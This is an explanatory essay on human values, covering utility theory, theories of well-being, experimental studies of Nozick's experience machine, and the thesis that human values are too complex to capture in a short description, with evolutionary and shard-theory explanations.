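# The complexity of human values and whether conflicting values can be reconciled

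## What does it mean to value something?

Human values are the things people consider good, such as knowledge or justice, and the ideals they try to live by. In *What is value?* (2015), Tappolet and Rossi observe that everyday talk of "values" covers both. Ethics is the study of which things are good and which actions are right. Metaethics is the study of what judgements about what is good or right refer to, and whether anything makes them true. Both fields have to deal with the fact that people care about many things, often cannot have all of them, and disagree about which matter most.

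Joan is a nurse whose father can no longer live alone. A hospital on another continent has offered her the kind of work she has trained for since she was twenty, but if she accepts, her father will spend his last years in the care of strangers. Sartre (1946) gave a famous version of the same dilemma, about a student torn between looking after his mother and joining the French Resistance. We need a few distinctions to say exactly what conflicts in a case like Joan's and what it would take to resolve it.

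### Final and instrumental value

Suppose a friend asks Joan what is good about the post abroad. She might answer that it pays well and, if the friend persists, that the money would clear her debts, and that without debts she would worry less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the argument that if one thing owes its goodness to a second, and the second to a third, the series must end in something that doesn't owe its goodness to anything else. Philosophers say that something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because it helps bring about something else. A thing can have both, as nursing does for Joan if she finds it worth doing for its own sake and also lives on the salary. A few philosophers reject the argument, including Monroe Beardsley, who held that all value is derivative.

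Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, but the two can differ. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe intrinsic value as value that depends on a thing's internal properties, and final value as value "as an end". A standard example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If it is worth keeping for its own sake, that is because of its history, since an identical pen without that history would not be. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are such cases.

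The difference between final and instrumental value matters for conflict because two people who want the same thing only as a means may find that each can get what they are really after. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each sees only a choice between dividing the fruit and fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds to propagate the tree and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so one division gives each of them everything they cared about. This conflict is easy to resolve because the two aims do not overlap. Had both wanted the seeds, reflection would only have clarified what they were fighting about. Joan's conflict would disappear if she wanted the distant post only for the money and a local hospital matched the salary. It persists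 because she values both the work and her father's company for their own sakes.

Something can also be good for a person without being good overall. Health is good for whoever has it, even a villain, but one can consistently think that the villain's health makes the world worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A person's well-being is how well their life goes for them, and there are rival theories of what it consists in. For Joan's case, it is enough that "staying would be better for my father" and "going would be better for me" can both be true without settling which outcome is better overall.

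### Valuing and wanting

People also want things they do not value. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and feels a desire to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to inflict it. More often, a person wants something that does have value, but wants it far more strongly than they think its value warrants. After a bad night with her father, Joan may want to be on the plane more than anything else and still judge that staying is better.

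Watson traces the distinction to Plato. He associates David Hume with the view that reason works out how to satisfy the desires a person already has. In Plato's view, reason also judges what is worth having, and that judgement itself motivates the person. Whether a want is a case of valuing then depends on its source. Wants with the same content can have different sources. For example, a person can want to eat out of hunger or because they think it good to be well nourished.

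Two of Watson's other characters show why this matters for conflict. One man has chosen celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, although he sees some value in sex. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Both abstain, but only the first thinks he is giving up something worth having. Joan is in the first man's position, since she will lose something she thinks worth having whichever way she chooses. A conflict between a value and a stray urge involves no such loss, and the sensible response may just be to get rid of the urge.

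Philosophers disagree about what valuing is, if it is more than wanting. Rossi et al. list the common accounts: a desire for the thing, a second-order desire (a desire about one's own desires), a belief that the thing is valuable, caring about it, or some mixture of these. They reject all of these and argue that to value something is to have a sentiment toward it, so there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. Most questions about reconciling values don't require settling this disagreement, but they do require distinguishing valuing from wanting, because a method that adds up everything people want will also count the squash player's wish to injure his opponent.

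### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, where an agent is anyone who can deliberate and act. Many economists define preferences by choices, so whatever people pick is what they prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. Under the second definition, but not the first, the squash player can strike his opponent and still have preferred not to.

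Suppose Joan has a third option, a duller post two hours away that would let her come home at weekends. She ranks staying first, the nearby post second and the distant post last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would record this ranking, but so would 100, 2 and 1, because only the order means anything. Early in the twentieth century, the "ordinalists", among them Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that anyone could ever learn more than the order of someone's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee. The choice shows that tea has the greater utility for them, but it is unclear how anyone could find out that it has twice as much.

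In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this question by asking about gambles, following an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Suppose staying, Joan's best outcome, has the number 1, and the distant post, her worst, has the number 0. Joan compares having the nearby post for certain with a fair coin toss between staying and the distant post. If she finds them equally good, the nearby post lies exactly halfway between her best and worst outcomes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If she prefers the nearby post, its number is above 0.5, and one can find it by raising the chance of staying until she is indifferent. If she becomes indifferent when that chance is three in four, the nearby post gets 0.75. The result is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents an agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles.

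This procedure assumes that Joan judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented in this way exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
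- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

Completeness and transitivity put the options in a single order. Continuity guarantees that some gamble matches the nearby post, and independence allows the numbers to combine by simple averaging.

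The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it by preferring B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each exchange, and so could start with A and end up with A again and less money. Continuity is plausible even when one of the outcomes is death. Few people would say that they would risk their lives for ten dollars, but most would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness is open to doubt because a person may have no ranking of options that differ greatly in kind.

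Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many now choose the larger prize. The second choice is the same as the first, except that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 in both options now pay nothing. Independence implies that this change should make no difference, and no utility function over sums of money fits both answers. Some take this as evidence that people are irrational, and others as evidence against independence. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone has a utility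 function.

The numbers also contain less information than they seem to. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so Joan's 0, 0.5 and 1 could equally be 1, 3 and 5. "Twice as good" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay about how good the long-term future could be, sets zero at near-term human extinction. A near-best future is then more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. Much of the argument about how fragile value is depends on such quantities, and the essay concedes that some reasonable moral views do not allow them.

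The numbers also can't be compared between people. Joan's brother might rank the three options as she does and give the same answers about every gamble, yet find all three tolerable while she finds one unbearable. Their utility functions would be identical. Claiming that she stands to lose more than he does requires a further assumption, and any attempt to add up a group's interests must either make such an assumption or avoid claims of this kind.

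### What "reconciling" values could mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers before the twentieth century took for granted something like moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. They treated goodness as a real property of good things. Thomas Hobbes was an early dissenter who favored subjectivism, the view that moral truths depend on attitudes. He held that a thing's goodness consists in someone's desire for it.

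Later versions of subjectivism appeal to improved attitudes instead of present ones. *What Would Lewis Do?* gives the simple example that what is good is what one desires in ideal circumstances. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Who "we" are matters because, if each person's own ideal desires settle what is good, two people may have different goods without either being mistaken. A definition in terms of "we" gives a common answer only if the people it covers would value the same things.

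Noncognitivists deny that value judgements are true or false. In the simplest version of this view, to call something good is to cheer for it. Their position on reconciling values is close to the subjectivist's, since both can appeal only to attitudes.

Suppose Joan's brother thinks she has a duty to stay, and she thinks she has none. If realism is correct, one of them is wrong, and reconciling their views means finding out which. A compromise isn't more likely to be right just because it falls between their views. If subjectivism is correct, each may be right relative to their own attitudes. Reconciling their views then means changing some of those attitudes or finding an arrangement that both can accept.

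The contrast is less sharp in practice. A realist can hold that there are several real values and that they conflict, so the right answer may still involve a loss. A subjectivist like Lewis can say that people make mistakes, because they can be wrong about what they would value under better conditions. And people who believe in a right answer still have to deal with neighbours who reject it. Forethought considers two ways a society might reach a near-best future even if few possible futures qualify. Most people might converge on the correct moral view and act on it, or a minority might hold that view and get most of the way there by compromising with the rest.

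### Where conflicts arise

Joan's conflict is within one person. John Dewey and James Tufts, whom London and Mohseni cite, separated two difficulties such a person may face. She may know what she thinks best and fail to do it, which is weakness of will. Or she may not know how to reconcile the things she values, in which case she needs to reflect, and more willpower won't help. The standard theory of utility offers little help with the second difficulty, because it assumes the agent's values are already settled. Joan's figure of 0.5 for the nearby post records how she has weighed her father against her work, but it doesn't help her decide how to weigh them.

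A conflict between people adds obstacles that Joan does not face when her own values conflict. Within herself, she can at least try to feel the pull of both sides, and she experiences both the loss and the gain from whatever she decides. But she and her brother have no common scale of utility, and each may have reason to misstate what they want. However, two people can trade, bargain, and sometimes go separate ways, which one person cannot do.

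Conflicts between different kinds of mind also raise the question of whose claims count. Joan and her brother disagree about what to do for their father, but neither doubts that he has a claim on them. Other animals have interests but cannot argue for them, and Forethought puts the number living in misery on farms at tens of billions every year. The essay also considers digital beings, minds that run on computers, which might one day exist and have interests of their own. People might own them and treat them as mere software, leaving them far worse off than they could have been. But if they had full voting rights and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control most of how society is run. On views that give human values special importance, this could mean losing nearly everything worthwhile.

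## What makes an outcome good for someone?

If Joan takes the post abroad, her father will live in a care home. Suppose his memory is failing and the staff, to keep him cheerful, tell him every evening that she visited that afternoon. He believes them and is as content as he would have been with her at home. Whether he is worse off depends on what well-being is.

*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) divides theories of well-being into the three families that Parfit (1984) distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for people for its own sake and only pain is bad for them, so on their view Joan's father has lost nothing. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and he wants Joan's company but isn't getting it. Objective list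 theorists hold that some things, perhaps including love and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, and he now has less of both.

### Hedonism

Parfit describes how some hedonists reach their view. They ask whether the things their opponents call good, such as knowledge, would still be good for someone who did not enjoy them and had no desire for them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that only the enjoyment mattered. Their case is also stronger because nobody needs an argument to see that agony is bad for the person in it.

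Hedonists then have to explain what pleasure is. According to Parfit, quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no felt quality in common. They are alike in that people want these experiences while having them. On the resulting view, which he calls preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences for someone is the one they prefer. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and a preference-hedonist can say that his life went better for it. Parfit finds some support for this view in people's reports that certain drugs leave a sensation unchanged but stop them from disliking it. We would regard these drugs as effective painkillers, which suggests that pain is bad because people dislike it.

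The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart raised a problem for hedonists who simply add up pleasure over time. Kraut (2024) restates it using "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If the oyster lives long enough, perhaps thousands of years, its total pleasure will exceed that of the best human life of eighty-five or ninety years. McTaggart accepted that the oyster would then have the better life. Few people can believe this, and Parfit offers a way to avoid this conclusion. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, and suggests judging by which life the person prefers as a whole, instead of adding up each day's small satisfactions. He expects he would prefer the fifty years.

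### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism concerns the source of pleasures, not their amount. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate their brains to give them any experience they wanted. Readers would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains.

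Nozick then removes the reasons for refusing that are unrelated to the question. People who lack imagination can choose from a library of experiences, two years' worth at a time, coming out briefly to select the next two. Inside, they won't know that they are in a tank, so that knowledge can't spoil anything. They need not stay outside to look after others, because everyone else can plug in too. Any distress beforehand is trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. If only experiences mattered, we would have no reason left to refuse, but Nozick expects us to refuse anyway.

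Robert Nozick suggests three reasons why we would not want to spend our lives floating in a tank, connected to a machine that gave us any experience we chose. We want to actually write a novel or make a friend, not only to feel as if we had. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine us to a reality made by people, with no contact with anything deeper.

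Nozick next imagines two machines that would supply what is missing. A transformation machine could first turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine could bring about in the world whatever we would have achieved. He thinks we would still not want to use them, perhaps because we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us.

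In a second version of the experience machine, from 1989, people plug in for the rest of their lives, and Nozick asks whether this would be the best life, not whether it would be better than something like torture. He also argues, without relying on the machine, that we would not wish our children a happy life that depended on never finding out that their spouse was unfaithful and their friends sneered at them. Most of us would also prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness were the same. John Stuart Mill tried to account for such judgements about quality by ranking some pleasures as "higher" than others, but Nozick objects that nobody has explained how much higher they are, or whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh them.

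Even if most people prefer reality, it does not follow that reality is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case against other explanations of why people refuse to plug into the machine.

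### What people choose

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year marketing and philosophy students to choose between reality and the machine in Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. A large majority chose reality, but about a third of that majority resisted part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction.

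De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had so far lived inside the machine, and to say whether they would like to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some of them nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

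Weijers then designed a case that favours neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in the machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose between reality and the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Participants say which choice would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers offered American adults a permanent place in a machine, and told one group that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own.

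| Case | Study | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | Weijers | about 80 | 45% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
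| Permanent place in a machine | Weijers | 140 | 58% |
| The same, family and friends already in machines | Weijers | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The prison case is weak evidence for this, because anyone has good reason to avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result of the reversed experiment without mentioning the prison. The Monaco case is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But the groups were tiny. A result of 54% among 24 people is compatible with a true figure from about a third to nearly three quarters. Rowland also points out that reversing the case does not remove the bias, because the machine is then the status quo.

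In Weijers's Boris case, the share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's original. He used intermediate versions to break this difference down. Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. The last change, the one aimed directly at status quo bias, therefore explains less than a third of the difference, although choosing for a stranger may weaken the bias too. Weijers concludes that his fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

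Rowland disagrees, because the machine in that case is also far more enjoyable. Someone could value reality and still think Boris should give it up for so much extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two answers. This is a good reply, but the result shows only that people give reality some weight, which could be just enough to break a tie.

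Relationships may matter more than reality or the status quo. In Weijers's later study, the share refusing the machine fell from 58% to 32% when the scenario had participants' family and friends already living in machines. Some of what looks like attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people. A hedonist could also explain the drop by saying that reality is less pleasant without one's family.

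Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's. Status quo bias probably explains some of the refusals in Nozick's original case. But Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so this bias does not explain why nearly everyone chooses reality for him when both lives are equally happy.

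### Desire satisfaction

Desire theorists can say that the experience machine is bad for people who want a real life and good for the few who don't. Nozick rejects this. He thinks contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters.

The main argument for desire theories is that what is good for a person has to appeal to them in some way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper about whether AI systems can have well-being, quotes Peter Railton's view that a person's good must be something they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. It would be strange to tell someone that their life was going superbly if nothing in it appealed to them. Desire theories also explain why very different lives can be good for different people.

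People want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. If satisfying any desire makes a life go better, the recovery was good for Parfit, which is hard to believe. He therefore considers a "Success Theory" that counts only desires about one's own life.

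It is not always clear which desires are about one's own life. Parfit imagines himself as an exile who can never hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory does not imply that his life went worse, because his wish for the child to live was not about his own life. But if the children's lives go badly because of his mistakes in raising them, the theory implies that his life has gone worse, even though he never finds out, because he has failed at something he tried to do. Parfit argues that it should make no difference if their troubles begin after his death, since death only guarantees that he won't find out. On this view, the comfort of Joan's father is not part of her well-being, but whether she was a good daughter to him may be.

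Some desires about one's own life also don't seem to count. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without would be very painful. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, this would be a great favour. Excluding desires that people would rather not have would also exclude the desire of someone in agony for the pain to stop, which clearly counts. Parfit counts only "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, so your preference not to be an addict counts but the individual morning cravings do not. The desire theorist Chris Heathwood instead distinguishes being disposed to go after something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only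 the second. This is close to Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing.

Global desires can themselves be a product of deprivation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that shrink to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), from a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were probably no healthier. If someone has learned to expect very little, a desire theorist may have to say that their life is going well, and so may a hedonist if the person is cheerful.

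One reply is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. Another, from Parfit, is to also consider the desires a person would have had in the other lives open to them. A woman who never went to school might be content, but if she would have had stronger desires as an engineer and satisfied them, that life would have been better for her. This helps in some cases, but it depends on comparing the strength of desires across very different lives. It also doesn't explain which adaptations are harmful. Someone who loses the use of their legs and takes up chess has adapted too, and few people would say that their love of chess doesn't count. We could say that the widows went without something everyone should have, but we would then be appealing to an objective list.

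### Objective lists

Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and awareness of true beauty. His examples of things that might be bad for them include betrayal, deception, loss of liberty and sadistic pleasure. One argument for such lists is that they match how people talk. Reichlin (2025) cites Guy Fletcher's observation in *The Desirability of the Good* that people asked what they ultimately want for their loved ones typically name several things, such as health, friendship and achievement, without supposing that these reduce to one.

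List theories are also more plausible when applied to some strange desires. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could have made important discoveries in applied mathematics. If he still prefers counting, the Success Theory implies that counting may be best for him. It has the same implication for someone who most wants to cause as much pain as possible without getting caught. One reply is that no real person who knew the facts would want such things, but Parfit thinks that wrong answers in imaginary cases still count against a theory.

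Critics object that a list does not explain why the things on it are good for us. If friendship and knowledge both are, there should be some reason why, and without one it is unclear how to decide whether religion or play belongs on the list. Reichlin describes several replies. Fletcher says that all explanations stop somewhere, and that hedonists have nothing informative to say about why pleasure is good. Andrew Moore holds that each good on the list makes itself good. Christopher Rice argues that demanding a single common feature assumes that pluralism is false.

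Reichlin thinks that these replies leave us relying too much on intuition, and proposes that the goods on the list are all desirable, in the following sense:

- Most people want them most of the time.
- Most people welcome them on getting them, even if they did not want them before.
- The satisfaction they give is lasting.
- People who have not noticed the benefit can come to appreciate it.
- People miss them deeply once they are gone, as they do with health and freedom.

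This account gives a way to decide what belongs on the list. Revenge doesn't belong because its satisfaction doesn't last, and Reichlin suspects that pleasure may not belong for the same reason. It is less clear that the account explains why the things on the list are good. Reichlin says that people's desires are evidence of a thing's value but don't create it, and that its desirability is grounded in human nature. A critic can then ask why something that fits human nature is good for a particular person, especially a hermit who has tried friendship and found it unrewarding.

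The hermit is the hardest case for list theories, because they seem to imply that a life could be excellent for someone who doesn't care about anything in it. Parfit ends his appendix by suggesting a view that avoids this implication, on which what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, love and the other goods on the list while strongly wanting them. Having them and wanting them would each be worth little without the other. If so, the hedonists' argument from subtraction fails, because removing the enjoyment may destroy the value of the whole even though enjoyment was never the only thing that mattered.

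### The case for a single good

Hedonists think people include friendship, knowledge and achievement on the lists because these reliably cause happiness, and that people mistake these causes of a single good for separate goods. Reichlin quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that knowledge, beauty and virtue matter only because they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended a version of Sidgwick's view in this century.

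A hedonist can explain why people would mistakenly believe that friendship matters apart from any happiness it brings. Someone who makes friends only for pleasure will probably enjoy friendship less than someone who cares about their friends, so even a hedonist has reason to value friends for their own sake. After a lifetime of doing so, people would probably feel that friendship itself matters. They would also be bad at judging cases like the experience machine, which separate happiness from its usual causes. Reichlin's conditions fit this explanation rather well, since two of them are about satisfaction. He replies that friendship makes a life better even when it means sharing a friend's suffering. A hedonist can answer that those periods are part of a relationship that brings more happiness than it takes away.

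Some evidence also suggests that ordinary people give happiness more weight than philosophers tend to. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues described a gifted painter and asked people how well his life went for him. They varied his happiness, whether he had ever wanted to be a painter, and how much he achieved. All three affected the answers, but happiness had an especially strong effect. The paper also cites experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Even after participants learned of the deception, their ratings of his life depended mainly on how he felt.

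These results are awkward for anyone who thinks common sense refutes hedonism, but they don't support hedonism either, since people also counted Richard's desires and achievements. The argument from many causes also has a weakness, because explaining how we came to value friendship for its own sake doesn't show that we are wrong to do so. Evolution presumably explains why we like pleasure, yet hedonists don't conclude that pleasure is worthless. They can answer that we are directly aware of how good pleasure is when we feel it, but some people would say the same about love. If Parfit is right that pleasures have no felt quality in common, hedonism's single good is less simple than it first seemed.

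The three theories' conclusions seldom differ much in ordinary life, because people mostly want the things on the lists and enjoy having them. Technology that could provide the enjoyment without the things themselves would change that.

### Value that is good for nobody

All of these theories are about what is good for someone, but G. E. Moore thought that some things are good without being good for anyone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he responded to Sidgwick's claim that it would not be rational to aim at beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will see. One is as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and the other is the ugliest we can conceive, "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, one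 outcome can be better than another without being better for anybody, and even a complete theory of well-being would leave out part of what makes outcomes good.

We can't consider the two worlds without picturing them, and our delight or disgust at the picture may affect our answer. Moore himself thought that unseen beauty had very little value compared with the experience of beauty. By *Ethics* (1912), he had concluded that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

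In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley described a similar case in environmental ethics. The last man on Earth, knowing that no other people will ever exist, sets about destroying every living thing he can. Many people feel that he does something wrong even if we ignore the suffering of animals and consider only the forests. Someone who thinks that only well-being matters could say that we are reacting to the man's character, since a person who burns down forests for no reason is usually dangerous. Others say that the trees have a good of their own, which he damages. On that view, their destruction is bad for the trees, but none of the three theories would count it as a loss of well-being unless trees can have feelings or desires, or there is a list of things that make a tree's life go well.

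## Why are human values complex?

If Moore was right about unseen beauty, it belongs with pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the other things that people seem to value for their own sake. Hedonists think that a single good, pleasure, explains most of this variety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that the variety is real and that no short description could capture what humans value without serious loss. This is the thesis of the complexity of value. The thesis is about people, but much of the argument concerns machines because Yudkowsky is mainly interested in how to tell a very capable machine what to aim for.

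### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high complexity, because it contains no pattern, so the program has to include nearly the whole record. The first million digits of pi look as disordered as the coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them. Hedonists in effect think that human values, like the digits of pi, look complex but have a short description.

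*Complexity of value*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and his fellow editors, last updated in 2016, argues that a machine's goals would have to contain a great deal of information for it to act well without looking at humans again. Ruling out another look at humans excludes instructions like "find out what people want and do that", which are short only because the machine would get the missing information from people.

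In one thought experiment, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first suggests filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, which a convinced hedonist might accept, and then a person living in a simulation. The instructor explains that the person's friends should be real, and the machine asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds something that the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

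The standard illustration of the thesis is a list from the American philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (1973). It covers things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including:

- being alive, conscious, active, healthy and strong
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty, and the experience of it
- virtue, love, friendship, cooperation and a fair distribution of good and bad things
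- a balanced life, achievement, power, self-expression and freedom
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty
- the respect of others

Frankena's list of values is short, so the number of items can't be the whole argument that human values are complex. A machine would also need a rule for each item that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones. For example, the list includes novelty, but Frankena didn't mean the kind found in television static, which changes constantly.

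The list might be shorter if some values are only means to others. Freedom usually makes people happier, for example, so perhaps they value it only for that reason. Arbital suggests testing such claims by looking for a better means to the same end. An agent that cared only about happiness and had enough power would ignore freedom and keep a huge number of brains in a state of bliss, because that would produce far more happiness. Anyone who thinks this outcome lacks something cannot value freedom only for the happiness it brings. As with the experience machine, a hedonist can reply that our reaction is a habit formed in a world where freedom and happiness go together.

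Our ancestors' brains evolved to answer factual questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes were poisonous, yet their descendants worked out how the planets move. According to Arbital, this was possible because factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Someone who learns it on a few problems can use it on very different ones. If values have no such core, someone who judges well in familiar cases may still judge badly in a new kind of case.

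Yudkowsky and his fellow editors also give a general reason to expect that attempts to reduce values to a simple principle will fail. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 256 possible bytes, so there are 256<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 256<sup>990</sup> programs of up to 990 bytes. Fewer than one string in a trillion trillion can therefore be shortened by at least ten bytes. This is correct for strings picked at random, but most things that interest us aren't random. Photographs, languages and the orbits of planets all have much shorter descriptions than a random string of the same size. Whether the same is true of values depends on where they come from.

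### One goal, many drives

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in later generations. Biologists call an organism's success at spreading its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives, its inclusive genetic fitness. We might expect evolution to have produced people who care only about fitness. Such people would eat only because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing. They would have no interest in sex with contraception.

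Humans value many things rather than reproduction alone because the animals from which we descend could not plan far ahead. An animal that eats fatty food in autumn may survive the winter and breed in spring, but it can't foresee this. Animals that found fat rewarding ate it anyway and left more descendants. Separate rewards for eating, sex, building nests, helping siblings and scaring off rivals evolved in the same way. Each reward came soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it, and was correlated with reproduction in the long run.

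These rewards had been in place for millions of years by the time brains capable of long-range planning appeared. Natural selection works by small changes to what already exists, and using the new ability to pursue the old rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the single goal of fitness. A brain with that goal would also have needed a good theory of what promotes fitness, a concept nobody had before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution's one criterion splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People still pursue what those rewards taught their ancestors to like, as well as newer pleasures such as chocolate and recordings of Bach, whether or not these help them reproduce.

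Contraception is good evidence for the main claim, because people who understand evolution well still use it and don't feel they are making a mistake. The evolutionary explanation doesn't establish how long a description of our drives would have to be, but it does suggest an upper limit. The human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, or roughly 750 million bytes, and most of what it does has nothing to do with values. If our values were all inborn, their description could not be longer than the genome.

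### What learning adds

People also acquire values during their lives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's view that experience builds values out of much simpler beginnings. When a child sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens whatever thoughts led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the child has a lasting tendency, which Pope and Turner call a "shard", to favour plans that involve friends. The shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. A person has many shards, and when several are active at once they push towards different plans. Joan's conflict between her father and her work would be an example.

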